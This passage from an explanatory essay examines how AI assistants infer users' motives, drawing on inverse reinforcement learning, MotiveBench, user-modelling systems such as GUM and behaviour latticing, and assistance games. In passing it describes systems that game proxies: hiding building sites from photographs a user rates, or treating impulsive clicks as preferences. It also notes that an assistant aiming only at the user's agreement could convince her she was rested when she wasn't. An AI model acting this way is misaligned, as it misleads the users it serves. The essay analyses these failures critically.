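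This reply seems right, though people only partly share the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and individuals changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An assistant would do well assuming that people usually avoid pain, and less well assuming that someone who cancels on a friend must not care about her.

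*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a practical way to supply what behaviour alone doesn't show. It trains a system to infer the reward from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is already known. An assistant might watch how people search when told to find a place to write, then look for the same signs in this user. This replaces a general assumption about how people reason with the assumption that she searches for herself much as other people search when told to.

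### When the assistant has the wrong model of how people choose

Suppose the assistant does assume that people tend towards what they want. It still needs a more exact model of how they choose, and the model will be wrong somewhere. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an inferred reward function survives, given unlimited data. For an assistant that uses the softmax model, the results are:

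| What the assistant gets wrong | Is it sure to find the best plan for her? | Is it sure to rank all plans correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| How noisy her choices are (β) | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of her mistakes, though the best action is still her most likely one | Yes | No |
| The pattern of her mistakes, and the best action is not her most likely one | No | No |
| How much less she values later rewards | No | No |
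| What her actions lead to | No | No |

With unlimited data, a wrong β stretches or shrinks all the differences between her options together and leaves their order unchanged. This explains the first row, which may seem surprising because changing β made a big difference to the probabilities after one click. A model that assumes people always choose the best option is much more fragile, because no error is small enough to be safe.

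An assistant that is nearly right about the last two rows can still end up with a reward function that is far from the right one. Skalse and Abate at first expected otherwise, but their next paper showed that this can happen. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all plans alike. The error can reach 0.5 however small the mistake about later rewards or about what actions lead to.

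In the market town example, gaining 90 points and then losing 100 cancelled out exactly at 0.9 per step. If the true figure is 0.91, the same detour is worth 90 − 91 = −1, and an assistant using that reward function would steer her around the town for no reason. If both numbers were a thousand times larger, the detour would lose 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else about the trip. With a smaller error, the numbers would have to be larger to have this effect, but some pair is always large enough.

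These are worst cases, since few people have strong feelings about a market town that cancel out when they leave it. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the trouble, provided the true one is still included. They also show that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the reward function, because people with opposite wants may act almost alike. With β at 1, someone who likes the cottage better by 0.01 picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, while someone who likes the flat better by the same amount picks the cottage 49.75 per cent of the time. In that example the mistake would hardly matter to her, since her preference is so slight.

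Habits are a more everyday danger. Suppose the user likes cottages better than the hotel by the station, by 1 point, but she has stayed at the hotel so often for work that she books it without thinking. We can represent the habit as extra points that affect her choice without reflecting anything she wants. The assistant knows nothing about the habit and uses the softmax model with β at 1:

| Strength of the habit | How often she books the hotel | What the assistant concludes |
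|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | She likes cottages better, by 1 |
| 0.5 | 38% | She likes cottages better, by 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 80% | She likes the hotel better, by 1.4 |

The weak habit makes the assistant underestimate how much she likes cottages, but it still recommends one. When the habit is strong, the hotel becomes her most likely choice even though she likes it less, so the assistant wrongly concludes that she prefers it. Another ten years of bookings would only make the assistant more confident in that mistake. It might learn more by watching what she books when the habit is weaker, for example on a new booking site that doesn't have the hotel saved. If she books cottages there about 73 per cent of the time, her old bookings probably didn't reflect a preference for the hotel.

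In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from how each one turns out. Suppose half her stays at a hotel go well, but she remembers two in five of the bad ones as good. She will think that 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent went well, and will behave exactly like someone with an accurate memory whose stays go well 70 per cent of the time. An observer who sees her bookings but not how the stays went can only guess which of these people she is.

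They also consider *confirmation bias*, in which a person who is confident that she likes the hotel is more likely to dismiss a bad night there. They prove that such a person may never leave a worse option, which from outside would look just like the strong habit. An observer could expose this bias by making the hotel disappoint her repeatedly and seeing whether she keeps going back when an unbiased person would give up. The test would miss someone whose only bias is overlooking some of the good nights, because she sees the bad ones accurately and gives up on the hotel like anyone else. Whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

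An assistant shouldn't spoil a user's holidays to learn about her motives, but if the hotel loses her booking, it can notice whether she returns.

The user may also be learning what she likes as she goes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. They ask what an observer can infer, and the answer depends on how the person learns. If we know only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, we can learn what she likes best but not how much she likes anything else. If her choices instead settle into the softmax pattern, and we fix β and the total of the rewards, we can also infer from their frequencies how much she prefers one option to another. Her continuing "mistakes" are then useful, because if she only ever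 picked her favourite, we couldn't tell what her second choice was.

### When her picture of the world is not the assistant's

The examples so far have the user and the assistant agreeing about what there is to want, such as desks, quiet and hotels, but they may not agree. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour reveals an agent's model of the world, including its beliefs about how one thing affects another. Behaviour reveals this model only partly, which limits what anyone can predict about the agent in new situations. It also makes the agent harder to help, because people want things as they picture them.

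A user might say that she is run down and wants to get over it. She thinks of being run down as a single condition that explains why she sleeps badly, can't concentrate and snaps at people. The assistant's model may contain only lack of sleep, worry and too little daylight, each making the others worse, with nothing that corresponds to "being run down". Or she might want a certain room because a poet she loves wrote his best book there, when according to the assistant's records he never entered it. What she wants then exists only in her picture of the world.

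AI alignment researchers call this the *pointers problem*. A person's idea of a thing works like a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of something stored elsewhere. The problem is to find what, if anything, her ideas point to in the world or in the assistant's model of it. Her reward function takes *latent variables* as inputs, which are things she infers but never observes directly.

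One might hope to avoid all this by showing her snapshots of possible outcomes and asking her to rank them. She could then use her own ideas, and the assistant would never need to understand them. But she can rank only what she sees, and what she cares about may be out of the frame. Say the assistant shows her photographs of two cottages:

| | How good it looks to her | How good it would be for her |
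|---|---|---|
| Pretty cottage, with a building site behind it | 8 | 3 |
| Plain cottage, with a field behind it | 6 | 6 |

She ranks the pretty cottage higher, so the assistant learns to book it. If a digger appears in one photograph and she marks it down, the assistant may learn only that she dislikes pictures of diggers, and choose cottages whose building sites don't show in the photographs. More photographs won't correct this, because she always ranks outcomes by what she believes about them, while what she wants depends on the outcomes themselves. For the same reason, she would rank a perfect impostor as high as her friend, even though she wants her real friend.

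Asking her to rank the assistant's actions ("book this one through that agency") fails for a different reason. She would have to foresee each action's results, and she may have come to the assistant because it can do that better.

There is a convincing case that assistants built on language models have learned from human writing what "desk" and "cottage" mean. The case is weaker for "run down", because two people can use the term fluently and still disagree about who is run down. Knowing what words mean also doesn't tell the assistant what to do about the poet's room, where she and the assistant both understand the words perfectly but the room is not what she thinks it is.

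A more promising idea is to judge the assistant's model by the user's own standards. It can contain different things from hers, as long as she has good reason to believe that its estimates track what she cares about. People already trust others this way. She might accept that her doctor can judge better than she can whether she has recovered, even though the doctor talks about sleep and blood tests and never says "run down". The estimate has to agree with the truth, because an assistant that aimed only to agree with her could succeed by convincing her that she was rested when she wasn't.

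This works only if there is something for the estimates to track. With the poet's room there isn't, and the user's past behaviour can't show what she would want once she knew it was the wrong room. She might lose interest, look for the right room, or decide that this one is worth visiting because pilgrims have been coming to it by mistake for a century. She might not trust her first reaction either. The assistant should tell her about the mistake before it books and give her time to think.

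Some of what she cares about never affects her choices. She may hope that a teacher she lost touch with years ago is well, but nothing she can book will affect that. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than their actions can show, and that an AI system should infer some of a person's values from their other values. If she wants her friend to recover from an illness, for instance, she presumably also wants the treatment to work. Such inferences are often safe, but they depend on her beliefs. She won't want the treatment to work if she thinks it made her friend ill.

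### What more watching cannot supply

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of how little a longer record can help. The proof uses two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same record of the user's behaviour. In one, she books the hotel by the station out of habit and would be better off in a cottage; in the other, she likes the hotel. Any method that relies on the record alone must recommend the cottage equally often in both worlds. If it does so 70 per cent of the time, it is right 70 per cent of the time in the first world and at most 30 per cent in the second. Whatever the figure, the method is right no more than half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more records of the same kind do not change that limit.

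The proof also indicates that anything that differs between the two worlds would help. A new situation may reveal such a difference, as the unfamiliar booking site did. An explanation can reveal it faster, for example if she remarks that she only books the hotel because her card details are saved there. A correction may be the most useful, since it responds to a guess the assistant has already made. If the assistant suggests the hotel and she says "not that place again", she has told it something it couldn't learn from eighty bookings in a hundred.

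But explanations and corrections are behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers everything a person would do, including what she would say, so the woman who hates desks could also always say the opposite of what she means. Her words help only if the assistant assumes that people usually mean what they say and know something about what they want. That assumption is reasonable, within the limits that the stocking survey and the swapped photographs suggest, but the assistant has to bring it to the conversation, just as it brought the assumption that β is positive.

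The assistant also can't tell from her bookings alone whether her habit is a mistake. In the worked example, it was stipulated that the extra points for the hotel reflected nothing she wanted, but a record of bookings wouldn't show that. If the assistant points out the pattern, she may be annoyed with herself and ask for a cottage. Or she may say that she has enough decisions to make and likes the hotel because she doesn't have to think about where to sleep.

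## When does an agent understand a motive rather than merely predict behaviour?

An assistant can predict that a user will book the hotel by the station without knowing whether she does so out of habit or to avoid making a decision. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that it understands her. We need to know what else understanding requires and how to tell whether an assistant has it.

### A saucer of mud

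In her book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe considered someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. Anscombe thought we can't make sense of this want until we learn what is desirable about the mud. If he told us it smelled of the river he grew up beside, we would begin to understand him.

Anscombe called an explanation of what a person finds desirable in the thing they want a *desirability characterization*. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, suggests that a typical one shows how the thing would meet a need that the person recognises in himself. Once we have this explanation, we stop asking why. For example, we would stop if we were told that a woman wants a cottage because it's quiet and she hasn't been sleeping, but not if we were told only that she likes cottages.

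Platts thinks people can't always explain their own desires in this way. He imagines an outsider who lives among people with an unfamiliar ritual, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. After a while the outsider feels moved to join in, though he can't yet say what is good about it. Platts calls this a halfway house, and thinks many of us are in the same position with many of our own desires. A lonely husband who kisses a photograph of his wife before he goes to sleep might struggle to explain what the kiss is for. So, unlike the man with the mud, a user who can't say what draws her to a cottage may see something in it that she, or someone who knows her well, could put into words with some effort.

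The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on a radio whenever he sees one that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he has nothing against silence. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio. Anyone who watched him for a day could predict what he would do in a room with a radio, but they wouldn't have learned what he sees in turning it on, because he sees nothing in it.

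### Is good prediction enough?

Some people would say that a model understands a user's motives well enough if it can predict her behaviour well enough. If a model could predict what she would book, what she would say if asked why, which alternatives she would accept and what she would later regret, it is hard to say what it would be missing. We credit our friends with understanding us on much the same evidence. Predictions are also easier to score than claims about motives.

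This is a good argument about a model that predicts everything, but working systems predict only a few kinds of behaviour in familiar conditions. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that success at such predictions can hide a failure when the real goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data don't directly measure. They call this kind of task an *inversion problem* and compare it to sonar, where a submarine commander receives only the times that sound takes to return and needs to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound to turn those times into distances. A system must likewise infer mental states from clicks and purchases, even though these look as if they need no conversion.

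Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It reliably reorders milk, but the owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit himself by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because the bags run out quickly, the pantry orders larger ones. It has correctly predicted what he will eat, but he is worse off. As with the hotel bookings, more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

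Something similar seems to have happened on Facebook. Kleinberg and colleagues report a 2022 audit which found that Newsfeed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race in the United States, or a different religion in India. The gap remained after the auditors allowed for how much users cared about the content. When asked, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The feature that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Newsfeed probably learned from quick, unthinking clicks and treated them as preferences.

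Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing hasty behaviour, such as clicking, with deliberate behaviour, such as reading to the end. A company could also survey a few users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and apply the result to everyone else. The researchers admit that nobody has a general method yet, but a partial one can still help. Search engines, for example, improved once their designers allowed for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top.

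The "preferences" they want to recover are what people would choose if they chose more consciously and deliberately. But the owner of the pantry had made a compromise with himself over Doritos, and the small bags gave his hasty side some of what it wanted. A system that counts only his deliberate wishes would clear the shelf, and he might reasonably object to that too. Deciding how much each side counts requires one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, which better psychology alone won't supply.

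### Three tests

If Anscombe is right, to understand a motive is to know what the person sees in the thing she wants. Someone who knows this should be able to do three things:

1. *Name the motive.* They can say what she sees in the thing, in words that would make the want intelligible to a stranger.
2. *Propose a substitute she accepts.* Something else that offers what she was after should also appeal to her, even if she has never considered it.
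3. *Predict when she would drop the goal.* She should lose interest if the thing stops offering what she was after, or if she gets that from somewhere else.

For the trip in March, the answers might be:

| Why she is going | A substitute she would accept | What would make her drop the trip |
|---|---|---|
| To rest | A quiet hotel inland | A fortnight of good sleep at home |
| To write | A colleague's empty office | Her editor cancels the piece |
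| To see her friend | Having the friend to stay | The friend has to go abroad |

The tests also distinguish the two explanations of her hotel bookings. Suppose the assistant offers to choose a good place for her every time. If she has been booking the hotel to avoid making decisions, she should be happy to give it up. If she books it out of habit, she may well keep booking it.

Each test is fairly easy to pass by luck. A motive such as "she wants to feel better" fits almost anyone. She might accept a substitute because it is cheap, and nearly everyone cancels a trip when they have flu. It is much harder for the assistant to pass all three tests in situations it hasn't seen before, with answers that would be wrong for most other people. The tests check only whether the assistant has grasped her motives, so it can pass them without having feelings or motives of its own.

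### Choosing a motive from a list

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify motives in 200 short scenarios. In one, an astrophysicist spends long evenings preparing a speech for a conference with very high standards, and seems unusually tense. The model has to choose her most likely motive from six options, which include impressing her colleagues, attracting funding and enjoying a challenge. The correct answer is that she fears her talk won't be good enough. Each scenario also has a question that gives a motive and asks what the character will do, and another that asks for both the motive and the behaviour.

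Language models drafted the questions from invented profiles, Amazon reviews and blog posts, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Of the 29 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, scoring 80.89 per cent, compared with 93.00 per cent for humans. Yong and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced models fall short of human reasoning about motives.

The two figures measure different things, though. A model got credit for a scenario only if it answered all three questions correctly. The human figure is the share of single questions on which the combined choice of five annotators matched the researchers' answer. Someone who gets 93 per cent of single questions right, with unrelated mistakes, will get all three right only about 80 per cent of the time (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93). GPT-4o's average on single questions also works out at 93 per cent, and it scored between 93.8 and 96.7 per cent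 on the questions about motives, depending on the source of the scenario.

Even this comparison is rough. The researchers revised some questions after seeing the annotators' choices, and they didn't report individual people's scores. At least four of the five annotators agreed on only 82.5 per cent of the questions, so individuals must often have disagreed with the consensus. The benchmark doesn't establish that people are better at this than GPT-4o was, and the models it tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

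GPT-4o scored lowest on scenarios about love and belonging, at 77 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for bodily needs such as food and sleep. If this carried over to the March example, the visit to the friend would be the hardest motive to recognise. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its overall score to 76 per cent. Yong and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning favours the most logical explanation over the one that most people find natural.

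In one question that GPT-4o got wrong, a country musician has been visiting barbecue restaurants across Texas and joining in the cooking. GPT-4o expected her to organise a charity concert for local causes. The official answer was that she would write a ballad about her experiences to deepen her connection with the community. The ballad seems more likely, but a musician could easily do either, and she is fictional, so nobody can ask her. The "correct" motive is whatever most annotators would expect, so a model can do well by knowing what usually moves people. That is useful, but an assistant also has to recognise when its user is unusual.

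MotiveBench therefore covers only the naming test, and in an easy form, because the right name is among the options. It also tests answers rather than actions, so an assistant could correctly choose "she wants to see her friend" and then book a week when the friend is away. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that people in real life carry out a series of actions without being asked what they will do next. They also cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 did well in conversation but struggled with social tasks in simulated settings. In their own results, GPT-4o was slightly better at working out motives from behaviour (94.5 per cent on average) than behaviour from motives (91.7 per cent).

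### Statements about a user

Two recent systems try to understand real people by watching them use their computers. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a *general user model*, or GUM, which turns screenshots, notifications or emails into statements about the user. It works like this:

1. A language model reads the new material and proposes statements, each with a reason and a confidence score. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it might infer with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that he needs a suit.
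2. The system searches for related statements that it has already stored. Statements about passing matters count for less as they age.
3. The language model revises the old statements in the light of the new ones, and raises or lowers its confidence.

Eighteen people tried GUM on their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements each. They rated 76 per cent of the statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The confidence scores were also fairly reliable, as measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a system that always gave a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. GUM scored 0.17, and its errors were mostly from giving too little confidence. A version that couldn't search its earlier statements scored 0.36.

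Accuracy is a modest achievement here, because many true statements about a person are trivial. Simpler versions of GUM were about as accurate as the full system, at 73 and 74 per cent. Typical statements were that someone was probably a frequent traveller, or found notifications from a certain website annoying. These describe habits and tastes, but little of what the person hopes to get from them. GUM sometimes inferred a motive. It concluded that one participant, who occasionally ordered food for delivery, valued convenience and was willing to pay for it, but this would fit most people who order food.

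Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, called Gumbo, that makes suggestions based on these statements. After the wedding invitation, it found Shaikh a place to rent a suit within his budget. Five people then let it watch their screens for five days, and two asked to keep it afterwards, which shows that anticipating a user's next task can be valuable. But Gumbo could suggest renting a suit by knowing what wedding guests usually need, without knowing why Shaikh wanted to go.

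### From behaviour to motives, layer by layer

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, set out to infer the reasons behind what people do. Their method builds on GUM's way of collecting screenshots but interprets them differently. Most earlier systems group observations that are similar or close together in time. *Behaviour latticing* looks for observations that might share a motive, even if they have nothing else in common. It builds three layers:

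1. *Observations.* Language models transcribe the screenshots and describe what the user did, concentrating on actions such as typing, pausing and deleting. Reading a sad article doesn't count as evidence that the user is sad.
2. *Insights from one day.* A model groups observations that conflict with each other or form a pattern, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can support several insights, or none.
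3. *Insights across days.* The model repeats the process on the daily insights. It looks for motives that recur, motives that appear only in certain settings, and contradictions between them. Each final insight keeps a record of the evidence below it.

Being free to reuse an observation matters because the same behaviour can have different explanations. Someone who juggles many administrative tasks may be prone to taking on too much if she also volunteers for more, or she may be using the tasks to put off important work if that work sits unfinished.

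In one example, a researcher the paper calls Amy asks ChatGPT whether some figures make sense, writes about the danger of relying too much on AI, and asks another chatbot to turn her notes into prose. A method that grouped observations by topic put the ones about her travel arrangements together. Latticing connected the three observations about AI and found a tension between how she works and what she studies.

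Nine people, eight of them graduate students in computer science, let the system record their screens for at least four days. They then rated equal numbers of its insights and GUM's statements, without any restriction to one topic, giving 174 ratings in all. For accuracy, they said how far they agreed that a statement was accurate. For depth, they said how far they agreed that it revealed "something important about who I am, not just what I do". Both scales ran from −3 to 3:

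| | Insights from latticing | Statements from GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average depth | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Average accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also say that their insights are deeper without sacrificing accuracy, but this is less certain. A paired t-test comparing accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this big would appear about 8 times in 100 if there were no real difference. A model that accounted for several ratings coming from the same person gave 0.09, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences instead of using their exact sizes, gave 0.04. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05, so only the Wilcoxon result is significant.

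With only nine people, a real loss of accuracy could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The best estimate is still that the insights were about 0.4 of a point less accurate. One would expect this from a system that takes more risks in its interpretations, and the loss may well be worth it. People still tended to agree that the insights were accurate.

### Acting on the insights

A second study tested whether the insights helped an assistant act. Zhao and colleagues built an assistant called Dawn, which watched 12 other students for at least four days. It drew its insights from the first three days and used the last day to find tasks it might help with, such as writing a report or preparing a presentation. For each of 35 tasks, the participants rated two actions that Dawn proposed and two from an assistant that knew about the task but had none of the insights, for a total of 140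 actions.

For a student preparing a doctoral presentation, the ordinary assistant offered to write an outline. Dawn's insights were that the student used AI partly to cope with gaps in her knowledge and looked for guidance in ambiguous situations, so it proposed a list of questions her committee might ask, with suggestions for answering them. For a student writing a report, the ordinary assistant again offered an outline. Dawn offered to split the work into small tasks with planned breaks, because the student tended to switch to social media when the work felt uncertain.

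Participants rated how well each action addressed their underlying needs on a scale from 1 to 7. Dawn's actions averaged 4.60, compared with 3.84 for the others (*p* = 0.01). Participants gave 28 of Dawn's 70 actions a 6 or 7, and 10 a 1 or 2. Both kinds of action scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to the substitute test. The student was working towards an outline, and Dawn proposed something else that she might find more helpful. But rating a proposal is easier than accepting it in place of the original plan. Dawn also proposed actions only for tasks where a model predicted that personal knowledge would make a big difference, which may have favoured Dawn. And the other assistant had neither the insights nor GUM's statements about the user, so we can't tell whether Dawn's advantage came from information about motives or would have come from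 any detailed personal information.

The agent was better at proposing actions than at carrying them out. It completed 72 per cent of those it attempted, and participants rated the quality at 3.78 on a seven-point scale, just below the midpoint. In one case it used outdated information from a student's files in a grant application. An agent can make mistakes like this even when it has correctly identified someone's motive.

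None of these studies asked a system to predict when someone would drop a goal. Such a prediction would be useful because researchers could check it against what the person did, whatever the person thought of it. After three days, the system could write down which projects a participant would abandon if a deadline moved or a collaborator left, and researchers could then wait for such changes to happen. This would take more than four days. Asking participants about hypothetical changes would be faster, but their answers would be less reliable than their behaviour.

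### Deep but false

An insight can sound profound and be wrong, and the depth ratings in the first study don't rule this out. A participant could agree that a statement touched on something important about her but doubt that it was true, and her rating would still raise the average for depth. A count of the statements that people rated as both deep and accurate would have helped.

Some of the system's insights were wrong. It concluded that one participant turned to social media and personal appointments when she felt pressure at work, which read too much into things she did without thinking. It observed another participant only during her spring break, and she didn't recognise herself in several of its insights. A third found some "dramatized".

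The system's instructions may have encouraged this, since they required at least three insights from each set of observations and a search for tensions and contradictions. A model following them couldn't report that a set of observations contained nothing of interest. The insights also lacked the confidence scores that GUM attached to its statements, so users couldn't tell a guess from a well-supported conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates or letting the model decline to interpret, though they consider both technically difficult.

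The system can also make errors about values. One participant spent time cooking with friends, and the system treated this as a harmful conflict with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. The insight still made him wonder, "do I have a problem?" Screenshots of how he divided his time couldn't establish that he ought to have divided it differently.

Something similar could easily happen in March. Suppose the user often closes her draft and then looks at places in her friend's town. A system that looks for tensions might conclude that she uses her friend to avoid writing. But perhaps this friend is her best reader, and she looks at the town when she is stuck because talking to her friend usually gets her going again. The observations would be the same in both cases, but she would react differently if her friend insisted on discussing the draft.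 This would put her off the trip if she wants to avoid writing, but make her keener to go if she wants a reader.

### What a user's agreement proves

Many participants recognised themselves in the insights. One said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, and another compared the experience to looking in a mirror. Someone who had tried GUM thought people should use it instead of zodiac signs.

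Participants may have accepted the insights for the same reason that people accept horoscopes. Psychologists use the term *Barnum effect* for people's readiness to accept vague descriptions as accurate portraits of themselves. One participant agreed that she pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, which may have been true of her but is probably true of most students. Neither study checked for the effect by mixing in insights about other participants. If people had rated these almost as highly as their own, their agreement would mean very little.

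The people in the experiment with swapped photographs readily explained choices they had never made, so they might also accept a system's explanation of choices they did make. Statements from an AI system also often sound authoritative. One of the latticing insights was that a participant often deferred to ChatGPT's phrasing even when she disagreed with it. If this is true, her agreement is weak evidence that the insight is correct.

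An insight about a user's motive might also become true because the user believes it, as Russell's account of desire allows. If the system tells a user that she is going away mainly for her friend, she may start planning the trip around the friend, and her later behaviour will then seem to confirm what the system said.

A user's denial doesn't prove that the system has misread her motive either. If Platts is right, people can want something before they can say what is desirable about it, and they may at first reject a description that they later accept. But the system should still lower its confidence, because a denial is evidence against its description. If it treated every denial as a sign that the user was hiding something from herself, no answer she gave could correct it.

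A user's agreement is stronger evidence when it is specific and commits them to something. One participant knew that he checked Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries, but hadn't connected these habits until an insight suggested that he judged himself by such measures. If he agreed and then accepted the assistant's offer to hide the rankings, his choice would support what he said. If the user in March agrees that she wants a reader for her draft and then happily swaps the cottage for a weekend of video calls with her friend, the assistant has much better evidence than her agreement alone.

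### What the assistant has to see

These systems learn about motives by collecting a great deal of private material. Shaikh and colleagues designed GUM to keep its statements on the user's own device, and added a filter based on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, which holds that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A doctor may discuss a patient's symptoms with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer. The filter uses what GUM has already inferred about the user to predict what she would want kept out. Even so, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements, about 4 per cent, as violating their privacy. That rate is high for a system that might produce hundreds of statements a week.

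In the latticing studies, participants could pause the recording and delete images, and the software discarded screenshots that contained certain words related to health or finance. These measures protect sensitive material on the screen but are less useful against sensitive conclusions drawn from ordinary material. For example, likes, rankings and salaries are hardly secret, but a person may not want anyone to know that he measures himself by them. Zhao and colleagues warn that others could use such insights for surveillance or persuasion, and suggest that future systems should learn when not to make an inference.

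The user's screen also shows what other people have written. Her friend may have written to her about an illness or a divorce without agreeing to let a machine use the message to work out why she wants a room in March. The user may have left the friend out of her request because she considered the visit private. If the assistant inferred the visit from her messages and announced it, it would have understood her motive but still done something she didn't want.

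## What should an assistant do while it is unsure what the user wants?

After the user opens the listing for the remote cottage, the assistant's probabilities are 0.58 for rest, 0.36 for writing and 0.06 for seeing her friend, as calculated earlier with Bayes' rule. It could book whatever looks best given those probabilities, ask her what the trip is for, wait for another click, or send her a shortlist to choose from. The right choice depends on how bad a mistake would be for her and how much an answer would reveal about what she wants.

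### A game in which one player knows the goal

Assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, make it possible to compare these options on one scale. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fix two faults in the idea that a robot should watch someone, infer her reward function and act on it. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a woman who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, watching is a poor way to learn. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot can't ask what the steam button does.

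The game has these parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the March example |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | S | Which places are free, what is booked |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Clicking, typing, cancelling |
| The assistant's actions | Aᴿ | Searching, asking, booking |
| How actions change the state | T | A booking takes a place off the market |
| The reward parameter | θ | What the trip is for |
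| The shared reward | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | How good the step is for her, given θ |
| The starting probabilities | P₀ | How common each purpose is |
| The discount factor | γ | How much a later reward counts |

The starting state and θ are chosen at random, and only the person sees θ. At each step, she and the assistant both see the state and act. They then receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ.

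Because the assistant's reward is her reward, nobody has to program it to be curious or modest. It benefits from asking whenever the answer would lead it to a better booking, and from waiting when it could learn as much from her next click with less bother. Since she knows θ, leaving the choice to her is sometimes best. If the assistant already knew θ, it would have no reason to ask and could just make the booking.

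Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ, so it doesn't need to remember the order of her clicks. This makes the best strategies much easier to compute than in most games with hidden information, though still hard in all but small games.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose three places are free in March. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each place would be for her under each purpose.

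| Place | Rest | Writing | Friend | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage without internet | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.80 |
| Cottage with internet | 7 | 8 | 0 | 6.95 |
| City flat near the friend | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2.83 |

The expected value weights each number, before rounding, by the probability of that purpose. If the assistant has to book now, it should book the cottage with internet as a sensible compromise, even though rest is her most likely purpose and another cottage is better for rest.

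Now suppose the assistant can ask what the trip is for, and she always answers correctly. If she says "rest", it books the cottage without internet and she gets 10. "Writing" gets her 8 and "my friend" gets her 10. Before asking, the assistant expects

0.58 × 10 + 0.36 × 8 + 0.06 × 10 = 9.28

This is 2.33 more than the 6.95 it can get by booking at once. The difference is the *value of information*, meaning how much an answer is expected to improve the assistant's choice, before subtracting the time and irritation the question causes her. The assistant should ask if those amount to less than 2.33.

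The stocking survey and the swapped photographs are reasons to expect less of her answer. Say she names her real purpose only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the other two 20 per cent of the time. The assistant applies Bayes' rule to what she says and books accordingly:

| She says | How often | Rest, writing, friend afterwards | Best booking | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest" | 43% | 0.81, 0.17, 0.03 | Cottage without internet | 8.06 |
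| "Writing" | 34% | 0.34, 0.63, 0.03 | Cottage with internet | 7.39 |
| "My friend" | 22% | 0.52, 0.32, 0.16 | Cottage with internet | 6.22 |

This averages about 7.42, so the question is now worth only 0.47. All of that value comes from the times she says "rest", because after either of the other two answers the assistant makes the same booking it would have made without asking. If she were right less than about 45 per cent of the time, no answer would change the booking, so the question would be worth nothing even if her answers were better than chance.

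An assistant that believed whatever she said would average 6.83, worse than one that never asked, because it would sometimes give up the safe compromise for a place that suits only a purpose she doesn't have. The shortlist carries the same risk. She gets the full 9.28, less the effort of reading about three places, if she picks the best one for herself, but only 6.83 if she picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent.

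In the last row of the table, she says she is going to see her friend, and the assistant books her a remote cottage. That should worry anyone building such an assistant. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that people who want to rest say "my friend" one time in five, which is hard to believe because few people would invent a visit. With a more realistic figure, the assistant would believe her. If it were still unsure, it could ask a second question, such as whether she would go if her friend were away. It should not book the cottage without telling her why.

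Free cancellation also changes the decision. If she can cancel until the end of February, and will know by then what the trip is for, the assistant can book the compromise now and change it later. If the other places are still available then, this is as good as knowing the trip's purpose today.

### Actions that double as messages

In an assistance game, the person can also take the assistant into account. She gains from being understood, so she may do something slightly worse for herself to make her goal clear.

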